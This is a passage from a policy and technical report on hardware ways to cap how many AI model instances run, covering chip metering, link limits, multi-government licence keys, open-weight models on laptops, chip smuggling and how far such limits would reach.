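5. If someone opens or drills into the enclosure, a separate circuit erases the secret keys. It can also blow tiny fuses on the AI chip, which disables it permanently.

A simpler enclosure would only show that someone had tampered with it. Petrie and Aarne think this is enough for checking past work, if inspectors can visit. It is not enough for a cap that must still hold after a government openly leaves an agreement, because the chips would already be running without a limit by the time an inspector saw the broken seals.

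This design could set different limits for different models, which counters on the chip can't easily do. But the guarantee processor needs access to much more of the owner's data, and it has to keep up with the chip. A modern network card carries up to 100 gigabytes per second. Ansari notes that nobody has published an estimate of how much performance the owner would lose by sending all traffic through such a processor.

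False alarms could also be expensive. If each enclosure wrongly detected tampering once in 100 years, a site with 100,000 chips would have almost three false alarms a day. If each alarm destroyed a chip, few companies would accept the system.

### How long it would take

Ansari's review, from April 2026, rates 20 mechanisms for governing AI hardware. The ones that could enforce a cap are among the least developed:

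| Mechanism | Rating | Meaning of the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on cluster size using outside network equipment | Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research |
| Metering on the chip | Requires R&D | Plausible, but no working prototype |
| Off-switches built into the chip | Requires R&D | The same |
| Licences that hardware enforces | Requires R&D | The same |
| Remote disabling | Requires R&D; politically speculative | The same, with strong objections from importing countries |
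| Link limits built into the chip | Speculative | No clear way to build it |
| Approval of training runs with several parties' keys | Speculative | The same |

Some parts do exist. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures a chip's power use in detail. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version of the guarantee processor in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

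Building the limit into new chips would take longer. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to make the hardware secure enough. Ansari adds four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in guarantee processors would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace older ones in leading AI development. If manufacturers started in January 2027, the replacement would happen between late 2030 and late 2034.

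### Limits on the links between chips

Another approach is to limit how much data chips can exchange. Operators would group chips in *pods*, with fast links inside each pod and slow ones between pods. Ansari describes a proposal from a Bureau of Industry and Security request for comment to limit links outside a pod to less than 1 gigabyte per second.

Limiting the bandwidth between pods would slow ordinary training, because pods that train a model together have to exchange updates to its weights. Scher and Thiergart give the example of training Llama 3.1 405B in pods of 128 H100s. Each pod has to send 812 gigabytes of updates and receive as much every 6.2 seconds, or 131 gigabytes per second in each direction. At 1 gigabyte per second, each exchange would take more than 13 minutes, and training would take about 130 times as long.

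Inference hardly needs these links. A GB200 rack sends out about 1.6 megabytes of text per second and takes in about 13 if users send eight tokens for each one they receive. Both rates are far below the limit.

Operators would still notice some effects. Copying Kimi K2.6's 500 gigabytes of weights into a pod would take more than eight minutes. A service like DeepSeek's would also have trouble if its prefill and decode servers were in separate pods. At 1,000 tokens per reply, the rack starts 400 replies a second, each with a 0.28-gigabyte cache, so moving the caches between pods would require 112 gigabytes per second. The operator could avoid this by running both stages in the same pod.

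The proposed limit may no longer do much to restrict training either. In newer methods, each pod trains alone for many steps before exchanging updates, which software compresses first. Scher and Thiergart estimate, very roughly, that each of these two techniques could cut the traffic by a factor of 100. The Llama pods would then need only 13 megabytes per second, and a link of 1 gigabyte per second could carry 76 times that. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, by Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), includes link limits in a proposed "pause button" for dangerous training. But Ansari reports that even they call the long-term usefulness of such limits "increasingly questionable".

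Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest a much lower limit of 1 megabit (125 kilobytes) per second. Loading the Llama model into a pod would take about 75 days at that speed, so the equipment would have a switch that allowed full speed perhaps once every 48 hours. Cameras would watch the switch, and a metal cage around each pod would block hidden radio links.

### Could a data limit cap output?

Scher and Thiergart chose a limit of 1 megabit per second on outgoing data so that their H100 pods could still do inference. A GB200 rack running Kimi K2.6 would produce almost 13 times that much. At four bytes per token, the limit would allow about 31,000 tokens per second, enough for about 890 instances at chatbot speed instead of the 11,400 the rack could otherwise run. A tight limit on outgoing data might therefore seem to cap a rack's total output.

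The operator could get around this by compressing the text. Much of a language model's output is predictable, so software at the receiving end can fill in a lot of it from little information. Scher and Thiergart think tokens would probably compress to less than one bit each. Even at one bit each, the link could carry a million tokens per second, more than twice what the rack can produce.

Agents also write many tokens that never need to leave the pod. If GPT-5 used 100,000 tokens on an hour-long software task and the finished code were 2,000 tokens long, only 2 per cent of the text would have to leave. A link that carried 31,000 tokens of finished code per second could support about 1.6 million tokens of total output per second without compression, four times the rack's capacity. The operator could put the computers that test the code inside the pod, and bring in large files when the switch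 allowed full speed.

A data limit would restrict a picture generator or a busy chatbot much more than a group of agents working for days on one problem. A one-megabyte picture uses as much data as 250,000 tokens of text and would take eight seconds to send. But people who worry about the number of running copies tend to care most about the agents.

Link limits could, however, stop a pod from running a large model. A pod of two GB200 chips has 372 gigabytes of memory, too little for Kimi K2.6. An operator could split the model between two pods, but if each token required sending 7,000 two-byte numbers, a link limited to 125 kilobytes per second would allow only about nine tokens per second. The looser limit of 1 gigabyte per second would allow about 71,000.

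### Licences that companies already sell

Some companies already sell hardware and software with limits of this kind. Intel On Demand lets customers pay to activate features on certain server processors, including a security feature and a circuit that speeds up data analysis, according to TechPowerUp. Intel's documentation describes an attestation service that lets customers confirm that the On Demand hardware is genuine and check its firmware. This is a close precedent for a chip that needs a licence to run at full speed, but activating a feature doesn't limit how many people or programs use it.

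IBM lets mainframe customers set a *defined capacity* for part of a machine. The system calculates average use over the past four hours and holds back work when the average exceeds the limit. Customers set this limit because their software bills depend on how much capacity they use. The limit applies to the total amount of work, regardless of how many programs it comes from.

Of these precedents, only a licence server counts instances. An engineering firm might buy 20 "floating" licences for a design program that 50 of its engineers use. Each copy of the program takes a licence from the server when it opens and returns it when it closes. If all 20 are in use, the next engineer has to wait. An AI company's gateway could do the same with 11,400 permits, one for each active stream of tokens.

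The server can count copies of the program because the program's maker decided what a copy is and wrote the code that requests permission. A customer who removed that code could run unlimited copies. Most businesses don't try, because they need updates and support and could be sued. The seller loses little if a few customers cheat. A government that is secretly breaking a treaty runs its own software, so it has no supplier that could withhold support or sue.

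Software licences also show how the choice of unit affects what customers do. In *How Does EDA Licensing Structure Affect Carbon Emissions?*, Sivakumar and Gerstlauer (2026) found that licensing chip-design software per processor core per year gives customers a reason to replace their processors, since a faster core gets more work out of the same licence. A cap on instances would similarly encourage operators to run fewer, faster instances.

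### Who holds the key

In May 2025 Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois and former particle physicist, told Reuters that he planned a bill to keep AI chips from starting up unless they were licensed under export controls. The bill would have directed American regulators to write the rules. The Chip Security Act, which Foster helped introduce later that month, does not require chips to block unlicensed use in this way.

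The main objection to operating licences is that whoever issues them can turn off another country's computers. The chips stop if the issuer does nothing, so it doesn't need to send a command or break into anything. If the United States held the only key, it could shut down hospitals' and banks' AI services in any country that had bought the chips during a trade dispute or a war. Chinese officials already suspect American chips of having hidden controls, and an operating licence would be an open one. Ansari considers the objection political and doubts that better engineering could remove it.

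Petrie and colleagues reply that a licence could require signatures from several governments. How much this helps depends on the number of signatures. Suppose five governments hold keys:

| Signatures needed | Who can shut down a country's chips | Who can license chips without limit |
|---|---|---|
| One | All five, by refusing together | Any one government |
| Three | Any three | Any three |
| Five | Any one | All five together |

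If one signature is enough, no country has to fear a shutdown, but each can license its own chips for as much work as it likes. If all five must sign, any one of them can shut down the others' chips by refusing to sign. Three signatures seem the best compromise, but a country would still need to trust that no three of the others would combine against it. The United States and China couldn't solve this between themselves, because with two keys, either each side can license its own chips without limit or each can shut down the other's. They would need other governments that both trusted, and Ansari found no detailed design for this.

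The length of a licence is a similar choice. If licences last a few days, a broken internet connection does little harm, and a refusal to renew them still takes effect quickly. A country with a year's worth of licences would have a year to find other chips, and could ignore any new limit during that time.

Petrie and colleagues also suggest a *baseline ruleset*, a set of uses that would remain available without a licence. It might include small clusters and inference on an approved model with approved safeguards. This would protect ordinary services from a political shutdown, but it would not limit the number of instances of the approved model. Mistakes in the baseline would also be hard to fix, because an owner who benefited from one could refuse the update.

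They also suggest a scheme with no outside key-holder, in which an owner commits its own chips to a rule for a fixed period, in a way that it can't reverse and others can verify. Two rivals could make matching commitments and renew them well before they expired. Neither could turn off the other's chips, but either could let its own commitment lapse after giving notice. This looks more acceptable than a shared key for countries that want a limit but fear having their chips shut down.

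### What a chip could count

O'Gara and colleagues list quantities a chip could meter, including clock cycles, arithmetic operations, bytes moved to and from memory, bytes sent over links, and energy. Capping operations would be the most useful for limiting a known model's total output. In the earlier example of compute accounting, Kimi K2.6 needed about 1.08 trillion operations to write one token and read the eight that went with it. A licence for 10^21 operations would therefore cover about 926 million written tokens, enough to run 306 instances for a day or ten for a month at 35 tokens per second each.

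None of these meters would reveal which of the two the operator had chosen. Epoch AI's formulas for an ideal GB200 rack, with 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out per user, show how little the readings depend on the number of instances:

| Instances at once | Tokens per second for each | Total tokens per second | Arithmetic capacity in use | Memory speed in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,088 | 109,000 | 16% | 100% |
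| 869 | 767 | 667,000 | 100% | 100% |
| 8,690 | 77 | 667,000 | 100% | 40% |

A meter that counted bytes read from memory would give the same reading for 100 instances as for 869. A meter that counted operations could distinguish 100 from 869, but not 869 from 8,690. A meter that counted clock cycles would run at the same rate in all three cases.

At each decode step, the serving software puts the numbers for every conversation into one large table, with a row for each, and the chip multiplies the whole table by the weights. A table with 512 rows might hold the next token for 512 users, 512 tokens from one user's prompt, or guesses from speculative decoding for about 100 users. The chip does the same multiplication each time, and only the serving software keeps a list of which rows belong to which conversation.

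A guarantee processor could come closer to counting instances by allowing only approved serving software to run and reading its list of active conversations. The count would depend on what the software treated as a conversation. If the cap was tight, the chatbot company could make ten customers' work appear on the list as one instance by putting their emails into a single request, having the model shorten them one after another, and dividing up the reply afterwards.

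## Hardware that a limit would not reach

A cap on a model fails if enough chips outside the cap can run the same model. The number of such chips depends on how much memory the model needs, who can get its weights, and who owns the hardware.

### Which machines can run which models

At 4 bits per weight, Kimi K2.6 takes up 500 gigabytes, but a model with 27 billion weights takes up only about 14. In practice the size is slightly larger, because developers often store a few sensitive weights at higher precision. Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) gives 15 gigabytes for Qwen3.6 27B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The table applies this to several models that anyone can download.

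| Model | Weights in memory | Hardware that can hold it | Would a rule on data-centre chips reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 27B | 15 GB | A laptop with 32 GB, or one gaming GPU | No |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, heavily compressed | 81 GB | A laptop with 128 GB | No |
| Inkling-Small | 180 GB | One B300 | Yes |
| Kimi K2.6 | 500 GB | Three GB200s | Mostly |
| Kimi K3 | 1,560 GB | Eight GB300s | Yes |

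The entry for Kimi K2.6 is "mostly" because some desktop computers come close. *Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants* (2026) lists its predecessor, Kimi K2.5, among the models that suit Apple's largest Mac Studios, which have up to 512 gigabytes of memory. The listed version of K2.5 is compressed to about 250 gigabytes.

Willison reports that someone has run Kimi K2.5 on a MacBook with 96 gigabytes of memory. The software left most of the weights on disk and loaded the experts used for each token. Kimi uses 32 billion weights per token, or 16 gigabytes at 4 bits. If a disk can read 6 gigabytes per second and none of those weights are already in memory, each token takes almost three seconds. That is too slow for most purposes, though keeping some weights in memory reduces the delay.

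Small models run much faster. The computer has to read all 15 gigabytes of Qwen3.6 27B for every token, because it isn't a mixture-of-experts model. The latest top-end MacBook Pro reads 614 gigabytes per second, which allows at most 41 tokens per second for one user. Cheaper machines are slower. In tests with 32,000-token prompts, *OpenJarvis* (2026) measured about 7 tokens per second for a similar model on a $1,999 computer, close to the 8 tokens per second that Epoch AI uses for the speed of human thought.

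### How far behind the small models are

Epoch AI found in August 2025 that the best models that fit on one top gaming GPU costing under $2,500 matched the world's best models from 6 to 12 months earlier.

Scores from 2026 suggest that the gap hasn't grown. Tunguz, in *Birds Don't Fly Like Planes*, reports that Qwen3.8-27B, running on a laptop, scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model about 28 times its size, scored 51. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 had matched OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which came out 3.4 months earlier. GLM-5.2 was out by mid-June and Qwen3.8-27B by the end of August, so the laptop model reached roughly GPT-5.4's score about six months after GPT-5.4 came out.

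A report by Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, put the best open model that fits on one GPU lower, at 40 points, 23 below the top, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The report used data up to 1 September. Its figure is hard to reconcile with a score of 52 unless Mozilla's chart left out the newest Qwen model.

Benchmarks may also make small models look better than they are. Epoch AI notes that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular tests, so the lag in real work may be longer. *What a Local LLM Can Do in 2026* (Lasn, 2026) reports 138 checks on versions of Google's Gemma 4 that fit on a MacBook. These versions passed nearly every routine check, such as calling a tool or pulling data out of a sentence, but made mistakes in more exacting work. The smallest got at most three of six text-matching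 patterns right. The largest got all ten of its functions to work, but only five when Lasn let it reason first.

So the lag seems to be about 6 to 12 months on benchmarks, and longer on difficult work. The models that a laptop can run are also improving quickly. On an earlier version of the same index, the best model for a 128-gigabyte MacBook scored 10 points in May 2024 and 47 in May 2026, while the maximum memory stayed the same.

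### Models that anyone can download

Binding relies on keeping the weights or a key secret, so it can't work for open-weight models. Even if a government persuaded a developer to stop publishing its weights, existing copies would still work.

Open-weight models are widely used. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that in August 2026 they produced 60 per cent of the tokens requested by American users of OpenRouter, an American service that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models. Most of these open-weight models were Chinese. OpenRouter's users are not typical, because they have chosen a service that makes it easy to switch to a cheaper model. Mozilla estimated in its first report, in July, that open models handled about a third of real-world AI use but earned only 4 per cent of the revenue.

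An authority cannot learn from either figure how many instances are running. A company that runs a model on its own computers sends no requests through OpenRouter and pays nobody for tokens. The Republican chairmen of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, warned in their November 2026 report on Chinese open-weight models that router data could "drastically understate" how common the models are. They found the models widespread in the American economy but had trouble tracking how much companies used them, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*.

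The chairmen had to ask companies directly. Airbnb told them it used models from Alibaba in customer support, and DoorDash had approved several families of Chinese models. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, had built its own model on Kimi K2.5. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that Anysphere has since told the committees it will look into phasing out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk. The chairmen recommended keeping Chinese models out of federal systems, federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. Such rules could change what large companies use, but they wouldn't reach copies on private computers.

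The largest open-weight models still need a lot of hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, and the setup in Mozilla's report uses 64 or more accelerators. Mozilla says such a model is open, but most people who have it cannot run it. Many K3 users therefore depend on hosting companies. In July, OpenRouter was offering the model from seven providers (Willison, 2026). A rule that covered data centres could apply to those hosts even though the weights are public.

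### Who has the chips

Regulating only the few companies that develop the strongest models would miss much of the world's AI hardware, though a government might find it simplest. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents of AI computing power by the end of 2025, of which 12 to 16 million were probably in operation, depending on how long buyers took to install them. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used fewer than 4 million, or around 20 to 30 per cent of the working total.

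Cloud companies that run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers might account for another 5 per cent. Google and Meta owned about a third of the world total, but their AI labs used only about half of that. Even with those labs included, the five best-equipped developers probably had less than half of the world total.

A rule that covered only OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would therefore miss at least 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power, or about 12 million H100-equivalents if 16 million were running worldwide. Many of the uncovered chips rank products or recommend videos, and some are poor at running large language models. But if only 1 per cent of the uncovered computing power were in GB200 racks, those roughly 660 racks could run about 7.5 million instances of Kimi K2.6 at chatbot speed with 8,000-token contexts.

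A limit applied to particular developers could come to cover more of the world's computing power. OpenAI roughly quadrupled its computing power in each of 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if two companies together started with 20 per cent of the world's total and kept quadrupling their computing power each year while the world's stock kept tripling, they would have about 40 per cent after two and a half years and 80 per cent within five. It offers this as an illustration, because chip production might not keep up.

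Regulating the owners of data centres would reach more hardware sooner. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and Meta owned another tenth. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips, so a cloud company could rent the same racks to someone else when a contract ended. A rule attached to the data centre would still apply to the new tenant.

### Chips that officials can't see

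Even a rule covering every known data centre would miss smuggled chips. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese government records, trade data and company records. It found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. It also identified 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.

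The universities paid about $30,000 per chip. At that price, the purchases and shipments together come to about 500 chips, worth far less than the $1 billion of smuggled chips in the Financial Times investigation. But C4ADS counted only chips that documents named, and it considers its totals almost certainly too low.

The largest case C4ADS examined is more ambiguous. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025. C4ADS found that the company's ultimate owners may have ties to China. That gives officials good reason to check where the hardware is, but doesn't show that Megaspeed sent it to China.

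Most of the chips outside any tracking system are there legally, because their makers sold them before such systems existed. These chips will become a smaller share of the total as companies install new ones. If manufacturers built tracking into every chip sold from January 2027 and the world's stock kept tripling each year, untracked chips would make up a third of the total at the end of 2027 and a ninth at the end of 2028, assuming none wore out. There would still be just as many of them, though, and better software could let them run more instances than they do now.

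An American export rule would also miss Chinese-made chips, since it doesn't control what Huawei sells in China. The House Select Committee on China concluded in April 2026 that China still couldn't make frontier AI chips at the scale, yield or sophistication it wanted. Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution researcher, told the committee that China was working on every layer of AI, from chips to applications. DeepSeek is now adapting its software from Nvidia's programming system to Huawei's, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*.

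Weaker chips seriously hinder training a leading model but hinder serving it less. At its peak in early 2025, DeepSeek's whole service used 278 servers, or 2,224 H800s. If a Chinese chip could do a quarter of an H800's work, about 8,900 of them could have replaced those H800s. A country could make that many even if its output fell far short of Nvidia's. A treaty meant to cap inference in China would therefore have to cover Chinese chip factories as well as imports.

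### Spreading inference over small sites and homes

Scher and Thiergart suggest that a treaty against large training runs might exempt data centres with few AI chips, though they worry that many small sites could train a model together. For inference, the exemption would be a loophole, because replicas of a model don't need to communicate with one another. An operator could put one rack in each of 100 buildings and lose little except convenience.

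Homes are less suitable for large models. Suppose 25 people each have a gaming GPU with 24 gigabytes of memory, and they split Kimi K2.6 between them. Each GPU holds 20 gigabytes of weights, which leaves 4 gigabytes for other uses. To produce a token, the first GPU runs its layers and passes the result to the second, and so on. If each message takes 20 milliseconds, the trip around all 25 homes takes half a second, so no instance can exceed two tokens per second without speculative decoding.

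The home internet connections also limit the group's total output. If the model passes on 7,000 two-byte numbers per token, each message is 14 kilobytes, and a home that can upload 20 megabits per second can send about 179 a second. But the group must also pass along every token of the prompt, and a user in Epoch AI's example sends eight tokens for each one received. That leaves about 20 written tokens per second for all 25 homes, less than one chatbot user normally gets. Matching a single GB200 rack this way would take about 500,000 gaming GPUs.

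Faster connections would increase total output but do little to reduce the delay between homes. Slow connections would hurt training far more than inference. In the Llama 3.1 405B example, each pod needed 131 gigabytes per second, which is more than 50,000 times what one of these homes can upload. Newer training methods would close much of that gap, but not all of it.

If the 25 people used a 27-billion-weight model instead, each GPU could hold the whole model and run it with no traffic between homes. Osman (2026), in *The Desktop Frontier*, says that eight RTX 3090s, gaming GPUs from 2020, can run about 15 agents at once with Qwen3.5-27B. The same eight cards were once needed to load a single Llama 2 70B. At Osman's rate, the 25 homes could run about 47 agents. Osman sells software for local AI and doesn't give the speed or context length, so this is only a rough indication.

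### When partial coverage is enough

Supporters of a limit can reasonably argue that it doesn't have to reach every chip. Much of the hardware outside an export ban or a treaty is slow, expensive or too small for the strongest models, so the limit may still be worth having.

The cost difference alone is large. The $1,999 computer produces 7 tokens per second, so matching a GB200 rack's 400,000 would take about 57,000 of them, costing $114 million. At $30,000 per H100-equivalent, the rack's computing power is worth about $5.5 million. The two models do similar amounts of arithmetic per token, but the small computer was serving only one user at a time, and batching would reduce the gap. *Intelligence per Watt* (2025) also found local chips less efficient than those in the cloud.

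These costs would discourage a company that wanted to sell millions of instances as a service, but they would matter less to a criminal group that needed 20 agents or a government willing to pay extra for secrecy.

A partial limit is therefore most useful when the dangerous work requires running one of the strongest models in many instances or at very high speed. The developer must also have kept the weights secret, or the model must be so large that only data centres can run it. The rule must also cover nearly all large data centres, including those that host open-weight models.

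How long such a limit would remain useful depends partly on who wants to evade it. Someone with a small unlisted data centre can use the best open-weight model, whatever its size. Epoch AI found that these models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of 6 to 7 months for cyber skills in October. For someone with only a gaming computer, the best guess for the lag is still 6 to 12 months, and longer for difficult work.

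Limits on chips could lengthen these delays, because the companies that release open-weight models need chips to train them. Tom's Hardware reported in November that tighter access to chips, together with American efforts to prevent distillation, might widen the Chinese lag to nine months. The evidence so far is mixed. On Artificial Analysis's current index, the leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. But on a fixed index that the engineer Sebastian Raschka uses to compare models over time, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a Claude model released only 64 days before it, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*

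Forecasts of what small hardware will run can be too cautious. In mid-2026 Osman predicted that a model as capable as GLM-5.2 would fit on one 32-gigabyte gaming GPU by late 2027, and called this conservative. Within months, Qwen3.8-27B matched GLM-5.2 on the Artificial Analysis index, although it surely knows less than GLM-5.2, which is 28 times its size. In *Mythos-class models will diffuse throughout the world by 2029*, Pateder expects models at the level of Anthropic's strongest public model of June 2026 to run on ordinary laptops by 2029. He thinks equal performance on real tasks will come 6 to 12 months after equal performance on benchmarks.

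Each new leading model would start its own period of protection, so a limit could keep the strongest systems of the day inside regulated data centres for as long as a gap remained. It can't do the same for a fixed level of skill, and some dangerous skills are already available. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, had turned security fixes in six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 per release. A limit might have given Firefox's developers several more months to prepare for such attacks, but anyone with access to a few suitable chips can now run GLM 5.3.
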